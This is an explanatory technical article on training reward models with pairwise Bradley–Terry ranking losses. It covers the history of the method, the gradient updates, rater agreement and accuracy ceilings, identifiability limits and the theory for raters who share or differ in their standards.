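# Training automated graders to match human raters with pairwise ranking losses

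## How a grader learns from pairs of answers

An automated grader is a model that scores answers in place of a human rater. Companies that build language models rely on graders because training and testing a model takes far more judgements than people can supply. In one common way to make a grader, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then adjusts the grader until it tends to score the picked answer higher than the other. The formula that penalises the grader when it fails to do this is called a pairwise ranking loss. If the grader's scores are then used to train another model, or to select among its outputs, researchers call the grader a reward model and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

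In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI wanted a model that writes good summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach with someone he met at a festival. One summary mentions the beach, the recent meeting and the question of what to bring. Another mentions the cycling, his nerves and the fact that this is his first date. Neither summary is plainly wrong. For pairs like this, a hired rater marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The loss uses only which summary the rater preferred, so each comparison is reduced to a post, a chosen summary and a rejected one. OpenAI released 64,832 of these comparisons. The grader should give a higher score to the summary the rater chose and, on posts that nobody has labelled, to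 the one a rater would choose.

### Why raters compare

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people can often choose between two responses when they would struggle to write an ideal one. This explains why developers collect judgements, but not why they ask raters to compare pairs, since a rater could also avoid writing by scoring each summary alone on a scale from 1 to 10.

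Such scores are hard to calibrate. One rater may give a 7 to an answer that another gives a 5, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) measured how much this matters with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to type in numbers or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers then turned the typed numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted the errors in both groups.

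| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
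| Relevance of image results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The error columns differ, so people were not comparing two things by scoring each in their head and checking which score was higher. Comparing was also faster in every task. The accuracy gains are less impressive for grading text, because the tasks most like judging answers, taglines and image relevance, show two of the smallest differences. Those two tasks also have no true answer, so their "error" means disagreement among the subjects. The large gains came on distances and circles, where most people can't give a good number.

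A comparison also carries less information than a rating, since it is a single bit and a rating can take up to 100 values. Shah and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of judgements, comparisons give better estimates only if their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores. Whether a regression grader, one trained to predict numerical ratings directly, does worse in practice has to be tested separately. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, Nathan Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

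### From handwriting to reward models

The statistics long predate language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that a person who sees the same two specimens on different occasions does not always choose the same one. He supposed that each look at a specimen of handwriting produces a momentary impression of its excellence, and that these impressions scatter around a typical value in a bell curve. The specimen that makes the better impression at that moment wins. The share of wins then determines the distance between the two typical values. In his simplest version, where impressions of all specimens scatter equally, the distance is 1.41 times the normal deviate of the winning share. A specimen that wins 62% of the time has a deviate of 0.31 and so sits 0.43 units above the other, where one unit is the standard deviation of impressions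 of a single specimen.

Thurstone built this model for one observer making many judgements. He needed a further assumption to pool the votes of a group, and he thought it safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". That condition is easy to overlook, and breaking it causes much of the trouble with modern graders.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that graders now use. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s for tournament results. Each item $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, this probability becomes the logistic function of $r_i - r_j$, the difference between two hidden scores. The model differs only slightly from Thurstone's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from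 Preferences* (2026) derives it by giving the score difference a logistic distribution instead of Thurstone's normal one. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale.

Both models attach a free-standing score to each item, so neither can score an item that nobody has compared. Researchers on web search removed that limit by computing the score from features of the item. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) lists three early methods that learn from pairs in this way: Ranking-SVM in 2002, RankBoost in 2003 and RankNet in 2005. *Deep Neural Network for Learning to Rank Query-Text Pairs* (2018) describes RankNet as a Bradley–Terry model whose scores come from a learned function, and mentions its use in Microsoft's search engine Bing. Reward models descend directly from RankNet, with a prompt in place of the query, an answer in place of the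 web page and a pretrained language model in place of the small network. Stiennon and colleagues credit their method to earlier work on learning to rank.

### One training step

Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that has one output. The model processes the prompt followed by an answer, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal vector at the last token (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model). That sum is the score, $r_\theta(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, where $\theta$ is all the grader's adjustable parameters. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard recipe, and notes that it discards the outputs at every earlier token.

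For each comparison the model runs on the chosen answer $y_c$ and on the rejected answer $y_r$, with the same parameters both times. Subtracting one score from the other gives the score gap, $\Delta = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes the gap into a number between 0 and 1, and the Bradley–Terry model treats that number as the probability that a rater would choose $y_c$. Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

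$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. Some papers write the loss for one comparison in the equivalent form $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Liu and colleagues note that if training changed only the last layer, the procedure would be logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. In practice, training changes the rest of the network too.

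Suppose the grader gives the first summary of the beach post a score of 1.2 and the second a score of 0.7. The gap is 0.5, and $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, so the grader predicts a 62% chance that a rater picks the first summary. If the rater picks it, the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. If the rater picks the second, the loss is $-\log 0.38 = 0.97$.

The update depends on the slope of the loss. Differentiating with respect to the two scores gives

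$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_\theta(x,y_c)} = -(1-\sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_\theta(x,y_r)} = +(1-\sigma(\Delta))$$

so the chosen answer's score gets a push upwards of size $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ and the rejected answer's score an equal push downwards. The parameters then move a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that carries out both pushes:

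$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

| Rater picks | Predicted probability of that choice | Loss | Push on the 1.2 score | Push on the 0.7 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary (score 1.2) | 0.62 | 0.47 | up 0.38 | down 0.38 |
| Second summary (score 0.7) | 0.38 | 0.97 | down 0.62 | up 0.62 |

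Now imagine many raters judging this one pair, with 62% choosing the first summary. The upward pushes on its score average 0.62 × 0.38 and the downward pushes 0.38 × 0.62. They cancel, and the gap stays at 0.5. So the loss does not need raters to agree. It settles on a gap whose logistic function equals the share of votes, and a more divided vote means a smaller gap. A unanimous pair never settles: any increase in the gap lowers the loss a little further. (This is the picture for one pair taken alone. In a real grader every pair shares the same parameters, and pairs pull against one another.)

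Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes how the loss behaves as the gap between two scores changes. Two equal scores give a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, and are still pushed apart with a force of 0.5. At a gap of 4, the push is 0.02 if the grader has the right order and 0.98 if it has the wrong one. The strongest pushes therefore come from confident errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says they come from pairs with similar scores, but that is true only among pairs the grader already orders correctly. If a rater clicks the wrong button on an easy pair that the grader has right, the mistaken label pushes about twice as hard as a mistaken label on a pair with equal scores.

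The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set a zero point after training by shifting their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. What else a score means depends on assumptions about the raters.

Two variants are common. If raters also record how much better the chosen answer is, developers can subtract a margin from the score gap before applying the logistic function, so that a clear win requires a wider gap. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta did this for its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank at larger scale. If raters can declare a tie, the target probability becomes one half, and training with this loss brings the two scores together. Burges notes that the target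 could also be the measured share of votes from several judges.

According to the textbook, developers usually go through the data only once because repeated passes cause overfitting, where the grader memorises its training comparisons and does worse on new ones. Pairs that share an answer can also cause overfitting. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI had raters rank 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The grader overfit when these pairs were shuffled in with the rest of the data, so OpenAI put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses.

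### Graders that write a verdict

A model can also judge a pair by producing text. *GRAM* (2025) compares the two designs. The scalar grader takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number, while a generative judge takes the prompt and both answers and returns a label such as "A" or "B", sometimes after writing out reasons. Training the generative judge raises the probability of the correct label, as in ordinary next-word prediction. Developers can also skip this training and instruct an existing language model to act as a judge.

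When there are many candidates, the scalar grader needs fewer runs than a judge that compares every pair. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 runs, while comparing every pair takes 120. Presentation order also can't affect the scalar grader's scores, because it processes each answer alone. A generative judge reads one answer before the other, so the order can influence its decision, and the textbook reproduces a widely used judging prompt that tells the model not to let this happen.

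*Think, then Score* (2026) argues for the pairwise loss based on its training signal. The loss moves two continuous scores in a definite direction, in proportion to the error $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. Reinforcement learning on a wrong verdict token makes that token less likely without indicating whether the right score was higher or lower. This criticism is fair for judges that write out a number from 1 to 10, but it is much weaker when the verdict is one of two letters, since lowering the probability of "A" mostly raises that of "B". The textbook reports that generative judges have tended to trail scalar graders on benchmarks for reward models.

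### Measuring success

The usual test is pairwise accuracy. Developers hold back some comparisons from training and measure how often the grader scores the rater's choice higher. Random guessing gets 50%. The size of the gap doesn't affect accuracy, so a correct ranking counts the same whether the scores are 1.2 and 0.7 or 6 and 0, though the loss is much lower in the second case.

Accuracy means little without knowing how often raters agree with one another. Raw agreement has its own problem, which is that two people flipping coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

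$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

where $A$ is the observed agreement and $E$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two answers appear in random order, each position wins about half the time, $E$ is one half, and kappa reduces to $2A - 1$. Agreement of 67% then gives a kappa of 0.34. On the conventional scale, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) sets out, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

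Kappa can mislead in the other direction when one label dominates. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports 89% agreement between raters on a two-way label, but a kappa of only 0.25 (using a version for more than two raters). Solving the formula for $E$, the agreement expected by chance, gives 0.85, because nearly every item carried the same label. Careful researchers therefore report both raw agreement and kappa.

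### Why 67% agreement is not a 67% ceiling

In one test on news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, and that a grader agreed with them almost as often. The grader may still have had more to learn, because the noise in both raters' choices affects how often they agree, while a grader that always picks the more popular answer adds no noise.

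For a given pair, let $q$ be the share of raters who would pick the more popular answer, somewhere between one half and 1. Two raters drawn at random agree if both pick it or both reject it:

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A grader that always scores the popular answer higher matches one random rater with probability $q$.

Suppose every pair is equally contentious, so that $q$ is the same throughout. Setting the agreement to 0.67 gives $2q^2 - 2q + 0.33 = 0$, and the root above one half is

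$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.67)-1}}{2} = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.34}}{2} \approx 0.79$$

The best possible grader matches a single rater 79% of the time, twelve points above what a second rater manages.

Suppose instead that raters are unanimous on a fraction $u$ of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two raters then agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others, so $u + (1-u)/2 = 0.67$ and $u = 0.34$. The best grader also matches a rater on all of the unanimous pairs and, because random choices can't be predicted, on only half of the others. Its ceiling is therefore 67%, the same as the agreement rate.

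Every other mixture falls between these two. On any single pair, $q - a = (2q-1)(1-q)$, which is never negative, so the ceiling is at least the agreement rate. Because $q = (1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$ is a concave function of $a$, the average of $q$ for a given overall agreement rate is highest when all pairs are equally contested. With balanced labels, the ceiling therefore lies between $A$ and $(1+\sqrt{\kappa})/2$.

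A single agreement figure can't show where the ceiling lies within that range, but a few pairs with three votes each can narrow it down. Raters in the Reddit data agreed with one another 72% of the time. On the pairs with enough shared votes, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers behaved like further raters from the same pool, agreement would rise to 78% if all pairs were equally contentious, and would not rise at all if raters were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. The observed rise is therefore close to the favourable end, at least for summaries and for raters whom the researchers had trained to agree with them.

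The ceiling also depends on the kind of label in the test set. If each test label is the majority of three votes, the equal-contention ceiling at 67% agreement rises from 79% to 89%, while the coin-flip ceiling stays at 67%. It is therefore hard to compare two graders by accuracy alone if they were tested on different kinds of label.

Published estimates of the ceiling measure different things. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared one randomly drawn rater's answer per item with the combined answers of all raters, repeated this 1,000 times, and used the average as an upper bound for models. It attributes any model score above the bound to error in the estimate. A simpler explanation is that the bound measures how well a typical rater matches the majority, and a grader that has learned the majority's choices should do better. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from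 Human Label Variation* (2026) calculates the ceiling item by item from the spread of labels, using one group of raters to set the ceiling and another to test the model. A model that exceeds this ceiling by more than the margin of error triggers a check for leaked test labels or a mismatched procedure. The method needs several raters per item, but most training sets have only one.

Matching raters is also different from being right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes that each item has a true label that nobody observes. If one rater is more likely to be right when another is, and the pool of raters is large, the average rater's accuracy against the true labels is at most roughly the square root of the agreement rate. For 67% agreement, that limit is 82%. Under the paper's assumptions, a model that matches the majority label more often than this is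 more accurate than the average rater. One demanding assumption is that when the majority is wrong, the model is right more often than it repeats the mistake. A grader trained on the same raters' votes is unlikely to satisfy this, because it also learns any habit the raters share, such as choosing whichever answer sounds more confident.

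## Theory when all raters share one standard

In the simplest theory, every answer has one true quality, all raters try to judge it, and they disagree only because they make mistakes. This is the most favourable case for the pairwise ranking loss. Even here, comparisons don't fully determine the score, and a grader that fits the comparisons well on average can still pick bad answers.

### Four assumptions

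In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) state the assumptions about raters behind the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a fixed true score. A rater perceives that score with some error and picks the answer that seems better. If the difference between the errors on two answers follows a standard logistic distribution centred on zero, the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

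The single-score model fails if an answer's worth depends on which answer it is compared with. For example, a plain answer may look good beside a padded one but thin beside a thorough one. No single score for each answer can then reproduce the raters' choices, and the trained scores are a compromise that depends on which pairs are in the data. A milder failure occurs when the raters' errors don't centre on zero. If all raters overvalue length, the grader learns quality plus a bonus for length, and more labels only make its estimate of that bonus more precise.

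**Errors that depend only on the score gap.** Some answers are harder to judge than others, but *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that standard reward modelling keeps the scores and drops this variation. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A is truly 2 units better than C, and B is 1 unit better than C. A covers an obscure subject, so the errors in comparing A with C have a standard deviation of 4, while those in comparing B with C have a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, A beats C 69% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two results puts A 0.81 above C and B 1.67 above C, so it wrongly ranks B above A. Comparing A with B directly would reveal the mistake, because A would win about 60% of the time.

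**Independent labels.** If a rater chose between each pair of three equally good answers by an independent coin flip, the choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, with each answer winning once. A rater who ranks the three answers never produces a cycle, so the pairs extracted from a ranking are not independent. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, still leads to the right scores, but less efficiently than fitting each ranking whole. In the paper's simulations, the difference was larger with nine answers per ranking than with four. This kind of dependence reduces precision. Dependence is more serious when one rater misreads the instructions and labels a thousand pairs, because the repeated mistake does not average out.

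**Transitive preferences.** Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that human preferences can instead form cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. If the dataset has equal numbers of each pair, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the grader gives each side a 50% chance in every comparison. If the dataset has no comparisons of C with A, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.69 above B and B scores 0.69 above C, and nothing in the data shows that the raters' preferences form a cycle.

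### What comparisons can identify

Even if all four assumptions hold, the loss depends only on score gaps, and in most datasets both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any function of the prompt, $C(x)$, to the scores therefore leaves the Bradley–Terry model unchanged. The added constant can differ from one prompt to the next.

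For example, suppose a grader uses logistic regression on feature differences and scores each answer as $w_a a + w_m m$, where $a$ is the answer's accuracy and $m$ is 1 if the prompt asks for code and 0 otherwise. Two answers to a coding prompt have features $(a, m)$ of $(0.8, 1)$ and $(0.3, 1)$, and two answers to a request for a recipe have $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0.4, 0)$. The difference in both pairs is $(0.5, 0)$, so the score gap is $0.5\,w_a$ and the loss does not depend on $w_m$.

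| Answer | Score if $w_a=2$, $w_m=0$ | Score if $w_a=2$, $w_m=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Code, more accurate | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Code, less accurate | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Recipe, more accurate | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Recipe, less accurate | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both columns fit the comparisons equally well, even though the better recipe has the highest score in one and ranks below both pieces of code in the other. Comparing a coding answer with a recipe would give a difference of 1 in the second feature and so provide information about $w_m$. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to limit comparisons to answers to the same prompt.

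Deleting $m$ from the model would let the weight on accuracy order all four answers, but the order across prompts would depend on the assumption that the prompt itself adds nothing, which no rater has confirmed. A neural grader takes the whole prompt as input and can represent almost any offset, so its initial weights and the details of training help determine which offset it learns.

Some gaps within a prompt can also be undetermined. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across those two pairs, the data don't determine the gap between A and C. The comparisons must form a connected network to determine all the gaps. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, but rescaling the scores changes them. Doubling a gap from 1 to 2, for example, raises the predicted chance of a win from 73% to 88%, so Raheja and Pochhi's term "scale-free" is inaccurate.

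### Why clean labels drive scores apart

A set of comparisons is separable if some setting of the grader's weights scores every chosen answer above the rejected one. In logistic regression, doubling those weights doubles every gap in score and lowers every term of the loss. The loss on a pair is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. As the weights grow, the total loss keeps falling towards zero, so no finite weights minimise it. This extends the earlier case of the unanimous pair to a whole dataset.

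Labels can be separable and still be wrong. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between the first two answers, but the single comparison makes the estimated gap between the first and third plus or minus infinity. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it does, the grader gives it the highest score.

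Most training sets have one label per pair, and a large network can usually memorise them, so a reward model's training data is normally close to separable. Developers can stop training early, for example after a single pass through the data, or cap the weights. The 2024 paper proposes softening the labels by moving the recorded choices part of the way towards the grader's own predictions after each pass. The predictions approach the true share of votes on pairs with many comparisons, while the labels on rare pairs soften before the gap between their scores can grow without limit.

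### Fewer comparisons than answers

Classical uses of the Bradley–Terry model had plenty of data. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot arena with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, or over 26,000 per model. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, roughly as many as a sorting algorithm needs, and the best known methods need on the order of $N \log^3 N$. Reward modelling typically has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ answers, because each answer appears in just one.

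With 80,000 answers, $N/2$ is 40,000 comparisons, while $N\log_2 N$ is about 1.3 million. The shortage is worse than this ratio suggests, because connecting $N$ items into one network takes at least $N-1$ comparisons, and $N/2$ leaves many isolated pairs. If each answer had its own independent score, nothing learned from one of these pairs could affect another.

The grader avoids this dependence on $N$ because, like RankNet, it computes every score from shared features. The number of features and how simply the score depends on them matter instead.

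Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the pairwise loss can recover the raters' choice probabilities, and so the true score gaps, as comparisons accumulate. Their theorem has several conditions:

- A fixed, known embedding turns each prompt and answer into $d$ numbers, and the true score is a smooth function of them.
- Lopsided pairs, where nearly every rater would choose the same answer, are rare.
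- The network's depth, width and number of non-zero weights grow at suitable rates with the data, and its weights stay bounded.
- Training gets close to the lowest achievable loss.

The error in the theorem is a capped measure of the distance between predicted and true choice probabilities. Apart from logarithmic factors and the network's depth, its bound shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta+d}}$$

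where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\beta$ measures smoothness and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how rare lopsided pairs are. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, with $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is about $-0.001$. Halving the bound would take $2^{1025}$ times as many comparisons. So the theorem establishes that the loss has the right target, but it can't explain why graders work with tens of thousands of labels. Perhaps the score depends on far fewer directions than the embedding has. With $d=10$, eleven times the data would be enough to halve the bound. The 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues remarks that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface, which would help, though neither theorem relies on it.

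Converting a probability $p$ back into a score gap also magnifies small errors, by a factor of about $1/(p(1-p))$. Mistaking 50% for 51% shifts the gap by 0.04, while mistaking 98% for 99% shifts it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare answers of similar quality. That follows if the aim is to measure gaps accurately, but close pairs also have the noisiest labels, so the theory alone isn't enough to decide which pairs raters should compare.

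### When the right order is enough

A grader may not need accurate gaps between scores. Sun and colleagues argue that developers use it to find the best answer, and any scores that put the answers in the right order will do that. They call this property order consistency, meaning that the grader scores one answer higher than another whenever its true score is higher. They replace the logistic assumption with a weaker one, that raters choose correctly at least half the time, and more often as the gap between true scores widens.

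Their formal guarantee is much weaker than the idea behind it. A grader that almost always agrees with the raters' noisy labels will also order most pairs correctly. If the grader disagrees with a fraction $e$ of labels, the share of pairs guaranteed to be in the correct order is at most $1-4\sqrt{e}$, even with the best choice of constants in their proposition. This beats a coin flip only if $e$ is below 1.6%, and the raters must be right about 97% of the time on nearly every pair. If 25% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect grader disagrees with that 25%, so the proposition doesn't apply.

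A grader with the true order agrees with raters most often if they are right more than half the time on every pair, even when agreement is far from perfect. For example, if raters are right 75% of the time on every pair, this grader agrees with 75% of new labels. Reversing a tenth of the pairs lowers its agreement to 70%, because on those pairs it now matches only the raters' mistakes. Reversals on very close pairs barely reduce agreement and are hard to detect, but picking the slightly worse of two similar answers also does little harm.

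Sun and colleagues propose a different loss based on order consistency. They label every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, then train an ordinary classifier on single answers instead of pairs. The score is the classifier's output before the logistic function. A pair can be ordered wrongly only if the classifier gets at least one of its two answers wrong, so reducing classification errors lowers an upper limit on ordering errors. The method works with any standard classifier, including decision trees. In their simulations, this loss held up better than the pairwise one when labels were noisy.

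The classifier estimates how often an answer wins its comparisons. If every answer is compared with opponents from the same pool, this win rate is its Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, and a better answer always has a higher one. If the pools differ, a worse answer can win more often. An answer with a true score of 2 wins 50% of the time against only equals, while an answer with a score of 0 wins 88% of the time against opponents at −2, so training pushes the classifier to rank the worse answer higher. The pairwise loss avoids this error because it takes the opponent into account.

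Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifier does well under noise because its target varies less than the pairwise probabilities do. This explanation is unconvincing because the variation that the target removes is information about the opponent, and without that information more of each label is unexplained.

### Uses that need more than order

Choosing the best of several answers to one prompt requires only their order. Other uses require more, because two kinds of change to the scores can affect them while preserving that order. One adds a different constant for each prompt, which has no effect on same-prompt comparisons. The other stretches some gaps between scores more than others.

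| Use of the grader | Effect of a constant per prompt | Effect of uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | None | None |
| Predicting how often raters will choose an answer | None | Wrong probabilities |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting | None at the optimum | A different trained model |
| Adding the scores of two graders, then selecting | None | Can change the winner |
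| One pass mark for all prompts | Changes which answers pass | Changes which answers pass unless the mark moves too |

Reinforcement learning is the most important exception because it is the main use of reward models. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of (score ÷ penalty strength), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The result depends on the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. Wang and colleagues consider two answers that beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw Bradley–Terry scores and a penalty strength of 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the answers. If developers first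 replace each score with the logarithm of the answer's chance of beating the reference, the factor falls to 1.01, even though the order of the scores stays the same.

Adding raw scores from different graders creates a similar problem, because an extreme result on one quality can make up for a poor result on another. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while a second beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The two answers' raw scores add up to the same total, but the transformed scores favour the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

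A grader that ranks every answer correctly can still train a model slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow if the grader gives nearly equal scores to the answers a model is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of those scores raised to the power $-1/3$. For example, a grader could rank every answer correctly but score all the likely ones between 0.50 and 0.51, using the rest of its range for text the model never writes. For any starting model, the researchers construct a perfectly accurate grader that trains it arbitrarily slowly compared with a much less accurate one. That construction uses a simplified model with a separate parameter for each answer, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the general point.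 The same grader can also separate one model's likely answers well and another's badly, so its accuracy alone can't determine how well it will train a given model.

Pass marks fail for a different reason. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* observes that relative scores give no trusted threshold for accepting an answer. Ordinary data also doesn't guarantee order consistency as Sun and colleagues define it. Their definition covers any two answers, even to different prompts, and same-prompt comparisons don't determine the order of answers across prompts.

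### Why a good average fit can mislead

The 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues gives a much faster learning rate than the neural-network theorem, in exchange for a stronger assumption: the true score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so that training has to find only the weights. Leaving out constants and a small regularisation term, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most about

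$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{M}+e^{-M}}$$

where $M$ is the largest size a score can have. Four times the comparisons halve the error, and the number of distinct answers doesn't appear. A wide range of scores is expensive, however. The factor $\gamma$ equals $p(1-p)$ for a pair whose gap is $M$, so this is again the cost of lopsided pairs. Raising $M$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 870. For scores that are not linear in their parameters, the paper's bound includes a term that doesn't vanish however much data arrives.

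The error in this formula is the root-mean-square error in the score gap over the training pairs. This average can hide large errors on a few pairs. If it is 0.1, the grader could be exact on 999 of every 1,000 pairs and off by 3.2 on the other. A held-out test drawn from the same mixture of pairs would hardly show the fault.

A system that optimises the score searches for the highest-scoring answer rather than sampling from that mixture, and scores can be far too high for answers with little data. In the example from Zhu and colleagues' 2024 paper, suppose there are ten poor answers, each compared once with the good one. Each has a 27% chance of winning by luck and receiving an unlimited score. There is a 96% chance that at least one does, and the system then selects a poor answer even though the grader fits the thousand other comparisons well. More data would eventually fix this if the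 set of answers and the mixture of pairs stayed the same. The problem persists if the rare pairs become rarer as the dataset grows, which is a reasonable description of open-ended text, where there are always answers that nobody has compared.

The 2023 paper proves that this can happen with only four answers. In its example, picking the top-scored answer loses at least 0.1 of true score on average, however many comparisons there are. The paper's remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each score, larger where comparisons are few, and pick the answer with the highest remaining score. The loss then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the data cover the features of the best answer. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the ordinary fit grew steadily more accurate but its top-scored answer remained a poor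 choice, while the pessimistic choice improved.

Nobody can compute that allowance exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for drifting as a rough substitute, since it keeps the trained model close to the kinds of answer that raters have compared. Both the allowance and the penalty also count against an excellent answer unlike any in the data, because nobody can tell from the comparisons whether it is excellent or a bad answer that scored well by luck.

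## Theory when raters hold different standards

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. One may prefer a short summary and another a thorough one, without either being mistaken. Collecting more labels can't resolve this disagreement, because the raters share no single standard of quality. A grader trained with a pairwise loss still gives each answer a single score, so training has to produce one ranking from conflicting preferences.

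In the ideal case, where comparisons are unlimited and the grader can give each answer any score, a grader trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by Borda score, which is an answer's win rate against randomly drawn alternatives. Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century voting rule ranks candidates the same way, giving a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

### Why the loss ranks by Borda score

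With three or more answers and raters who hold different standards, usually no set of scores has gaps that match the vote shares on every pair. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of raters who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. When no set of scores fits every pair, the pushes on an answer's score cancel only on average across its opponents.

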